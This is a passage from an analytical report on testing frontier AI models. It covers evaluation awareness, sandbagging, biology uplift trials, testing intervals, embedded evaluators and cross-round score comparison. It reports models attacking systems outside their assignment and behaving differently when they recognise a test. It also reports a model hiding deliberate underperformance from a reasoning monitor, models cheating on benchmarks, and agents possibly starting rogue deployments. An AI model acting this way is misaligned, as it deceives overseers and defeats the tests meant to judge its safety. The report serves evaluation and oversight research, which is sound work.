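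Testers can partly check their work by running the same test on a model they expect to fail. If that model also passes, the test is probably too weak.

### One model, two tests

OpenAI had such a comparison when it tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the evaluation its models were working on when they broke into Hugging Face, and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra never made a substantial attack on the shortcut, but GPT-5.6 Sol did 55.4% of the time, so the test could provoke the behaviour.

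OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says without qualification that the model went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases". The expanded system card, which OpenAI published six days after release, adds that the result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world, because the test involved only two planted services and unusually difficult problems.

AISI gave Astra difficult cyber tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs, it invented identities and tried to slip malicious code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. A team that did only 100 of those 500 runs would have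 had about a two in three chance of seeing no attacks.

Both tests measured whether a model stuck on a hard problem would attack someone it shouldn't. OpenAI's result was zero and AISI's was 12%, so a clean result on one test can be a poor guide to how a model will behave in a slightly different situation. AISI qualifies its finding by noting that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

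### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could let a model that misbehaves elsewhere pass every round.

Researchers measure models' awareness of being tested in several ways. In OpenAI's system card, Apollo and OpenAI count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compares six models in a test and in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic looks inside the model for signs that recognising a test affected a choice.

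| Setting | Share showing evaluation awareness | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception and sabotage tests of Astra | 41.1% in written reasoning, and 50.6% at maximum effort | 27.7% for GPT-5.5, against Astra's 41.1% |
| Astra on replayed coding tasks from OpenAI staff | 9.6% in written reasoning | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, and 0.76% in the original sessions |
| Six models in OpenAI's test of respect for warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% in written reasoning | 4.6% to 23.5% in similar real use |
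| Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43%, from signals inside the model | 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 |

Newer models tend to score higher, but the rows cannot be compared because the tests and measures differ. The figures from written reasoning are probably too low, because a model can detect a test without writing about it. These figures may also become less reliable, because a future model that rarely mentions tests may just have stopped writing down what it detects. When OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

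Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. All six models in the November study did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Their guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the testers wanted them to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In the second case, they perhaps took the genuine warnings for a trick. Infobae notes that the researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

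*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that suggests the opposite. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would have understated how often it takes the shortcut by a factor of about five.

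Testers therefore need to know which way evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, and by how much, before they can correct a clean result for it. They can't just subtract a fixed amount. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often test recognition shaped Mythos 5.2's choices but saying little about whether it made them better or worse. The criticism is fair because readers can't tell from the 43% figure whether to trust the model more or less.

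### What testers do about it

One approach is to make the test harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, replayed each conversation up to its last step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from there with simulated tools. An AI judge compared each of Astra's continuations with the original and mistook the continuation for the original 42.6% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, the figure would have been 50%.

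Astra did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34 of these tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap stayed about the same when OpenAI excluded all cases where either model had mentioned being tested. This is better evidence of improvement than the zero on ExploitGym, because the tasks were real and the misconduct was rare but visible, but it covers only one kind of work inside one company.

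Testers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress the signals linked to test recognition, then watch for changes in behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of doing this with that model. Cooperation with misuse rose modestly, while other results barely changed. One explanation is that test recognition had been improving the model's behaviour. Anthropic offered another: checking whether a request is a test is part of how the model detects malicious ones, so suppressing that check weakens a defence that would also work outside tests. thezvi thought Anthropic could easily have checked which explanation was right.

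Neither technique is a lasting solution. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next, so the same test can become less useful between rounds.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that test results are very hard to generalise beyond the tested settings. But he also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that today's models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Apollo had three days to test Astra and found high evaluation awareness, so it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

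### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also undermine a capability test by getting answers wrong on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told them to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor still caught GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly every question the model deliberately got wrong, but caught Astra on fewer than 11%.

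OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment shows what the model can do when told to, and gives no evidence that it sandbags of its own accord. But testers who find nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning can no longer conclude from this that a low score reflects a lack of ability.

A better check is to retrain a copy of the model on correct answers to similar questions. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had the knowledge already. Retraining needs deeper access that companies are often reluctant to give, so a report should state whether the testers could do it.

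### From the test to the laboratory bench

Even if a model doesn't deliberately underperform in a test, it may be more or less dangerous in the world than its score suggests. The best evidence on this comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

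The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). AI models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of similar laboratory problems, but the beginners in this trial struggled to get accurate help from them, especially with the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

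The numbers are far too small to prove that AI gives would-be bioweapon makers no help. The 95% confidence interval puts the AI group's success rate between about a quarter of the internet group's rate and 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

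There were also signs of a modest benefit. People with AI models did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

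The trial ended in August 2025, and most of the work used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Models have since improved a great deal, and people have become better at using them. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is still a good reason not to equate a high benchmark score with practical danger, but it does not show that a model released in late 2026 is safe.

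### What a report may claim

After a clean round, testers should write down what they did and what they did not find, and state the limits in the same sentence or the next. The table shows a hypothetical clean result under the hospital scope used earlier, with illustrative figures.

| Subject | The report may say | The report may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "With safeguards off and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the model failed to reach the patient records in all ten attempts on each network. On any one network, a success rate of up to 26% is compatible with this result." | "The model cannot break into a hospital network." |
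| Safeguards | "Our experts spent 400 hours attacking the products on sale. Their best method got working help with two of the eight forbidden steps." | "Nobody can get past the safeguards," or "Attacks succeed less than 1% of the time." |
| Conduct | "In 200 runs with an honest task, the model attacked nobody outside its permitted targets. If real use resembled these runs, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%." | "The model does not attack third parties." |
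| Evaluation awareness | "The model mentioned being tested in 40% of runs. We did not measure how this affected its behaviour." | "The model behaves the same way when nobody is watching." |

The safeguard finding has no percentage because 400 hours of expert work can't be counted as a set of identical attempts. A description of the best failed attack is more useful to the regulator, since an attacker who got help with two steps may later get help with four. If two teams worked separately, the overlap between their findings can also provide a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed.

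A company will be tempted to quote only the first half of each permitted statement. The rule could require any company that advertises a clean result to print the testers' full wording, including the version they tested and the date they finished.

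## How often to test

The date of a clean test result matters because the result gradually stops being true, at a rate that depends on what has changed since the test.

### What changes between rounds

A company knows when it changes an AI system by releasing a new model or giving an old one new tools or more computing power. But attackers also learn over time, which makes even an unchanged model easier to attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which grades the safety policies of twelve AI companies, notes that new kinds of attack can call for new safeguards even if a model's capabilities stay the same.

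These changes make different parts of a test report out of date. A new model needs a whole new round of testing. A new tool, such as a web browser, invalidates the findings on some risks but not others. A new attack technique affects the safeguard findings most. AISI's expert defeated one system in ten minutes because its weakness was already public.

A finding that a model has a dangerous capability also stays valid longer than a finding that it lacks one. If testers show that a model can break into a network, that remains true of the model, but a report that it couldn't holds only until someone finds a better way to use it.

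METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected the second, reassuring finding to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

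### The average delay before testers find a flaw

A simple model shows how much the interval matters. Suppose flaws appear evenly over time and testers run a round every T months. Each round finds a given flaw with probability p, even if earlier rounds missed it.

A new flaw waits T/2 months on average for the next round. If that round misses it, it waits another T months, and so on. The average number of misses before a success is 1/p − 1, so the average delay is

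T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

| Interval (T) | Chance that a round finds the flaw (p) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 13.5 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 9 months |
| 6 months | 90% | 3.7 months |
| 12 months | 50% | 18 months |
| 12 months | 90% | 7.3 months |

One thorough round of testing a year is better than two mediocre ones, and either is better than four rushed ones. If a law requires testing every six months but says nothing about quality, a company could meet each deadline with a four-day test like the one SecureBio got before the Astra release, and flaws might survive for years.

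The model underestimates the average delay because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose half of the flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and a round has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. The average chance is still 50%, but with six-monthly rounds the average delay is about 30 months rather than nine. Nearly all of that delay comes from the hard flaws, which take an average of 57 months to find.

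Doubling the number of rounds would cut the 30 months to 15. Keeping the rounds six months apart but raising the chance of finding a hard flaw from 10% to 30% would cut it to about 10 months. Testers with the same training and tools tend to miss the same things, so a regulator may gain more by sending a different team than by sending the same one more often.

The formula also stops at detection. The company still has to repair the flaw, and an attacker may have found it first.

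### The cheapest interval

Testing more often costs more money, so there must be some interval beyond which the extra rounds aren't worth it. Let c be the cost of a round, r the number of new flaws per month, and h the harm that an undetected flaw does each month. Testing then costs c/T per month on average. The flaws cost r × h × T(1/p − 1/2), since each one does harm for as long as it goes undetected. The first amount falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when

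T = √( c / (r h (1/p − 1/2)) ).

Testing every six months is cheapest if an undetected flaw does about $185,000 of harm a month. This assumes that a round costs $5 million, the amount that the fund Koivula and Tlaie propose might pay, that one serious flaw appears every two months, and that each round has a 50% chance of finding it. Under the same assumptions, the cheapest interval is three months if the harm is $740,000 a month, and a year if it is $46,000.

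The best interval varies with the inverse square root of harm, so harm has to quadruple before the interval halves. If the regulator picks an interval twice or half as long as the best one, the total cost rises by only 25%. So if six months is roughly right, choosing five or seven instead would make little difference.

The guess about harm could be wrong by far more than a factor of four. Suppose each undetected flaw carries a one in 1,000 chance per month of a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected harm is then $10 million a month per flaw, and the cheapest interval is about 25 days, which is shorter than a decent round of testing takes. Once rare disasters are included, the cheapest interval depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows.

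Nobody appears to have measured p, r or h for a leading AI model. Companies and testers know what their own rounds cost, but measuring p would require planting known flaws and counting how many the testers find. Cost and quality are also linked, since a team with more money and time should find more flaws. The formula can't show that six months is the right interval, but it is useful for making advocates of any interval state their assumptions.

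### Six months of AI progress

The pace at which models improve is slightly easier to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks to calculate a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

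In six months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 (2^(6/7)) if it doubles every seven months, and about 2.8 (2^(6/4)) if it doubles every four. If the best model in January can do tasks that take an expert four hours, the best model in July should manage tasks of about seven hours at the slower pace and eleven at the faster one.

These figures are less reliable than they look. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model tested with the same setup. By November, METR's researchers were warning in the full title of their quarterly update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,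 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

For choosing an interval, though, the rate of growth matters more than the level, and the estimate of the rate seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times contain a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

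A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data on its own research. The length of task that agents could do there at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. He is probably right that the chart exaggerates what agents can do in an office. But even OpenAI's figures suggest that a test result soon goes out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

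The pace of AI progress may also be rising. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the estimate.

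If METR's central estimate is right, AI now progresses about as much in six months as it previously did in a year. Someone who thought in early 2025 that six months was the right interval would now need to test about every three months to allow the same amount of change between rounds. The range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace gives an interval of between two and four and a half months. The estimate is also changing. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a system card published six weeks before METR's report had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. A law that fixes the interval should let the regulator change it without new legislation.

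### One company's year

Companies don't release models on a regulator's schedule. Suppose testing rounds began on 1 January and 1 July, and take some of Anthropic's 2026 releases as examples.

| Release | Date | Wait until the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (limited release) | April | Two to three months |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 22 days |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 101 days |
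| Haiku 5.5 | By early November | About eight weeks or more |

All five models came out between rounds. Changing the test dates wouldn't help much. With rounds on 1 March and 1 September, Fable 5 would have been tested 84 days after its release and Opus 5.5 after 160. The list is also incomplete, because Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 within the same year.

For Fable 5, even the 22-day wait would have been too long. The export controls came three days after its release, so a team arriving on 1 July would have been testing a product that had been off the market for most of those 22 days.

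### Fixed dates

Fixed test dates still have a great advantage, because testing does not depend on anyone admitting to a flaw. The test goes ahead on schedule even when a criminal group has found one and kept quiet. Fixed dates also let a testing organisation hire staff for work it knows is coming.

However, a company that knows the testers are coming on 1 July can tighten its filters in June and loosen them in August, after customers complain about refusals. The regulator could deal with this by giving each company a two-month window and choosing the start date within it at short notice. Staggering the windows would also keep the companies from all needing the same few biologists in the same week.

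### Triggers

Triggers tie testing to changes in a system. A round of testing before release could catch a flaw before customers or criminals can use the model.

In the delay model, testing just before release and every T months afterwards reduces the average delay for a flaw present at release from T(1/p − 1/2) to T(1/p − 1), because the flaw no longer waits for the first round. With six-monthly rounds and a 50% chance of detection, the average delay falls from nine months to six. Half of these flaws never reach the public, provided that the company repairs what the testers find.

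METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code, illustrates how many events might need to trigger testing at a company. Its imaginary developer runs light tests during development whenever effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) doubles. It repeats them after each phase of further training and before letting new teams use the model, giving it new tools or relying on it for important internal work. It runs a full assessment before release, after any material change, and every six months for the most capable models, with the Code's exemptions. METR doesn't claim that this schedule is ideal, but its triggers are a fairly complete list of the ways a system can change.

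Anthropic's safety policy used to require the company to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy around periodic Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. METR has since reviewed several of these reports.

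The old rule set a numerical threshold, which made it harder to argue that a change was too small to count. But the threshold was high enough that Anthropic could increase effective compute by 50% three times in a row, a 3.4-fold increase in total, without reaching it. Outsiders also couldn't easily check whether it had been reached, because Anthropic treats its compute figures as commercially sensitive. A Risk Report can cover dangers unrelated to compute, such as a new way of using an old model. But the company writes the report about itself, and reviewing it doesn't involve attacking the model.

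All triggers share the weakness that somebody has to decide whether they have been met. Companies that write their own policies tend to leave themselves discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant decisions, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company broke its commitments.

A test before release can also be limited in scope. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. It worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR tested whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research and did not set out to judge its alignment. This was a sensible use of the time, but the test was not a full adversarial round.

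### Continuous testing

The usual objection to continuous testing is its cost, and even for the same total effort, it would find flaws only slightly sooner than six-monthly rounds. If each round finds half of the flaws present, spreading that effort evenly gives a steady discovery rate of ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 11.6% a month. The average delay before a flaw is found is then 8.7 months, compared with nine for separate rounds.

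So spreading the work evenly saves little more than a week. Continuous testing needs some other justification, such as better access or cheap automation. A program can cheaply rerun every saved attack each night, but it would be much worse at inventing a new one.

The better argument concerns testers' access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose well before any finished model was ready for outsiders to test. Some of the worst dangers appear while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Others depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. An outside tester who sees only the final version through an interface can't check for these dangers, however often they test.

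Apollo therefore wants outsiders to work inside the company with the same access as an employee. But its argument is about loss of control. The product on sale is still the right thing to attack when testing for misuse by customers.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let in evaluators of this kind. Anthropic went first with Accenture, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

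The negotiations soon turned to who would control the reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). The companies were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

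Anthropic then gave METR better terms than that episode suggested. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that they can publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, on the lowest of three tiers, was reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needed permission to publish.

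OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of the company's monitoring.
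- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

The terms disappointed many researchers, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

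Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of the terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise, which seems fair. He adds that Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

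None of OpenAI's four projects is continuous. A project of six weeks or four months is a long round of testing with good access, and nobody has announced when the next one starts. The projects also concentrate on what models do of their own accord, and leave out the sustained attacks a criminal would make on a public product. Anthropic's work with Accenture includes testing safeguards, but that is the partnership with the awkward commercial tie. For now, embedded evaluators and a six-monthly rule would each cover a gap the other leaves.

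### Intervals in other industries

Banks, shops and nuclear power stations have had to undergo scheduled simulated attacks for some time, and none of these industries uses a single interval for all its tests.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires important financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. In these tests, skilled attackers imitate real criminals or spies and attack the firm's live systems. Regulators can ask a particular firm to do these tests more or less often. The Act also requires firms to run ordinary tests on their critical systems every year.

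The payment-card industry's security standard requires a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change, as well as automated scans for known weaknesses every three months. Companies that handle card data for others must also check every six months that the network holding the data is isolated from their other networks.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages a mock armed attack on each American nuclear power plant at least once every three years, with a trained team playing the intruders. The plants also run their own security exercises every year.

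The three-year intervals are probably due largely to cost and disruption. The attack phase of a threat-led bank test lasts at least twelve weeks, and a mistake could take down a live payment system. A power station's fences and corridors also change little in three years, but its guards' skills fade faster, so yearly exercises make sense. Card systems change all the time, and thieves can scan the whole internet for a newly published weakness within hours, which is a good reason to scan every quarter.

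A leading AI model changes at least as fast as a card system, and some of the harms people fear from it are closer to those of a reactor. Three years between tests would be too long. Even if each test had a 90% chance of finding a given flaw, the average delay before finding it would be 22 months, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model several times. But the other industries' practice of combining rare, expensive test attacks with frequent, cheap checks and a retest after major changes would work well for AI.

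### Combining dates and triggers

A mixed rule for AI could require a full round of testing before a more capable model goes on sale, and another for every covered model still on sale six months after its last full round began. Opus 5.5 would have had its first round before 22 September, and would be due for another around March if customers could still use it. A company that replaces its models quickly would do most of its testing at release. The six-month deadline would matter mainly for older models, which get less attention from their makers but which criminals can still use.

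Smaller changes need smaller tests. If a company gives an old model a web browser, testers could spend two weeks testing cyber offence and conduct, and skip the biology tests. If researchers publish a new way of disguising requests, testers could try it on every covered product within days. The regulator should be able to order either kind of test.

Between rounds, a program would rerun the saved attacks every night, and any embedded evaluators would keep working. If the evaluators noticed that a model had started to misbehave in training, the regulator would have grounds to hold the next round early.

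The main objection to such a mixture is the amount of work. A company with three releases a year could face three full rounds before release and several more on older models, and testers are already in short supply. If there are too few testers for all of these rounds, it would be better to narrow the ones on older models than to rush the ones before release. An older model's capabilities with its safeguards off will have changed little since the last round, so testers can reuse most of their earlier work on those capabilities and spend their time attacking the safeguards.

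## How to compare results across rounds

A rule with both dates and triggers would give the regulator several reports a year on each company, and the regulator will want to know whether the company's safeguards are improving. Suppose 20% of the testers' attacks worked on a company's model in January, and 30% worked on its successor in July. The safeguards may have got worse, but the testers may also have written stronger attacks, become better at carrying them out, or started counting partial answers as successes. If the regulator can't separate these causes, it could punish a company whose safeguards had improved.

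### Four causes of a change in score

A score can change because the model, the tests, the testers' skill and tools, or the scoring changed. The regulator mainly wants to know about the model, which a company can change without renaming it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a dispute over whether Claude Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. The dispute arose partly because Mythos Preview had two versions. The early one was very close to GPT-5.5, and the one from April was much stronger.

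Testers also change their tests. When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon suite in January, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

The testers' tools can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another, in results published on the same day. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort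 set to "none".

The press then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. With the standard harness for both models, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a large advance. Sol would also have gained from better software. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

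Finally, the same set of runs can produce very different scores. METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

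METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. In March, METR (2026) also described a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks when it had five attempts at each. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 also scored 71.4%, but as an average over single attempts. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% by that measure. Without the scoring rules, the two 71.4% scores would make the models look equal.

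### Anchor tasks and a fixed protocol

The simplest remedy is to reuse some secret test items, called anchor tasks, unchanged from round to round. If a new model does better on them than the old one did, easier questions can't be the reason.

A set of anchors alone would soon go out of date, because attackers invent new methods and models become too capable for old tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in the institute's narrow cyber suite on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer show whether a later model is better. Each round therefore needs new tests alongside the anchors, and the anchors should include some tasks that today's best model can't do.

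OpenAI used a similar combination for Astra, checking it against jailbreaks from earlier testing and then attacking it with the company's latest automated methods. The old jailbreaks aren't strictly anchors, because OpenAI has seen them and fixed the weaknesses they exploited. If they fail, OpenAI learns that the fixes have held, but little about how Astra would handle attacks the company hasn't seen.

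Testers also need a fixed protocol covering the amount of computing, tools, number of attempts, hours of expert work and scoring. UK AISI limits its narrow cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that results stay comparable over time, though it admits that this understates what the models can do. In a separate study listed on its blog, AISI found that raising such limits changes how fast AI appears to be progressing.

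So a fixed budget is best for measuring a trend, but testers who want to know how dangerous a model is should use the largest budget and best tools they can. They can do both if they label the results. ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both of its harnesses for this reason. Under the specimen rule, testers would report one result under last round's protocol and another from their best effort, so that readers would notice if a company quoted only the one that looked better.

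A change log would list every change to the tests, tools and scoring, with the reason for it and its estimated effect. METR's account of its March correction is a good example, since it explains the mistake and shows how the correction affected each model. Testers can recalculate old results only if they have kept full records of the runs, so the rule should require them to keep those records.

### Running the old model again

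In a bridging test, testers run the previous round's model through the new round's tests. To return to our example, suppose the testers do this in July and get these results:

| Share of attacks that worked | January's tests | July's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | Not run | 30% |

The new model did better than the old one on the same tests, even though the raw failure rate rose from 20% to 30% between rounds. July's tests defeat the old model 35% of the time, compared with 30% for the new one. Tougher testing therefore added 15 percentage points to the raw rate, and the model's improvement reduced it by five.

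If July's testers ran both models with July's tools and scoring, none of the other three causes can explain the difference between the results. If the old model is still on sale, the 35% also means that its customers and the public are less well protected than January's report suggested.

METR did something similar when it revised its suite. It was also moving to new testing software, so it first tested five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but METR judged that the software explained relatively little of the overall change. It then tested older models on the new tasks.

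On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes and GPT-5's was 214, a ratio of 1.5. Without those extra runs, a reader might have compared Opus 4.5's 320 minutes with GPT-5's old horizon of 138 minutes and concluded that Opus 4.5 could handle tasks 2.3 times as long.

On the old tasks, though, the ratio between the same two models was 2.1. A bridging test makes the comparison fair for one set of tests, but a different set can give a different result. METR found that the overall trend differed too, with the horizon since 2023 doubling every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. This is partly because the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

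### A duty to keep old models

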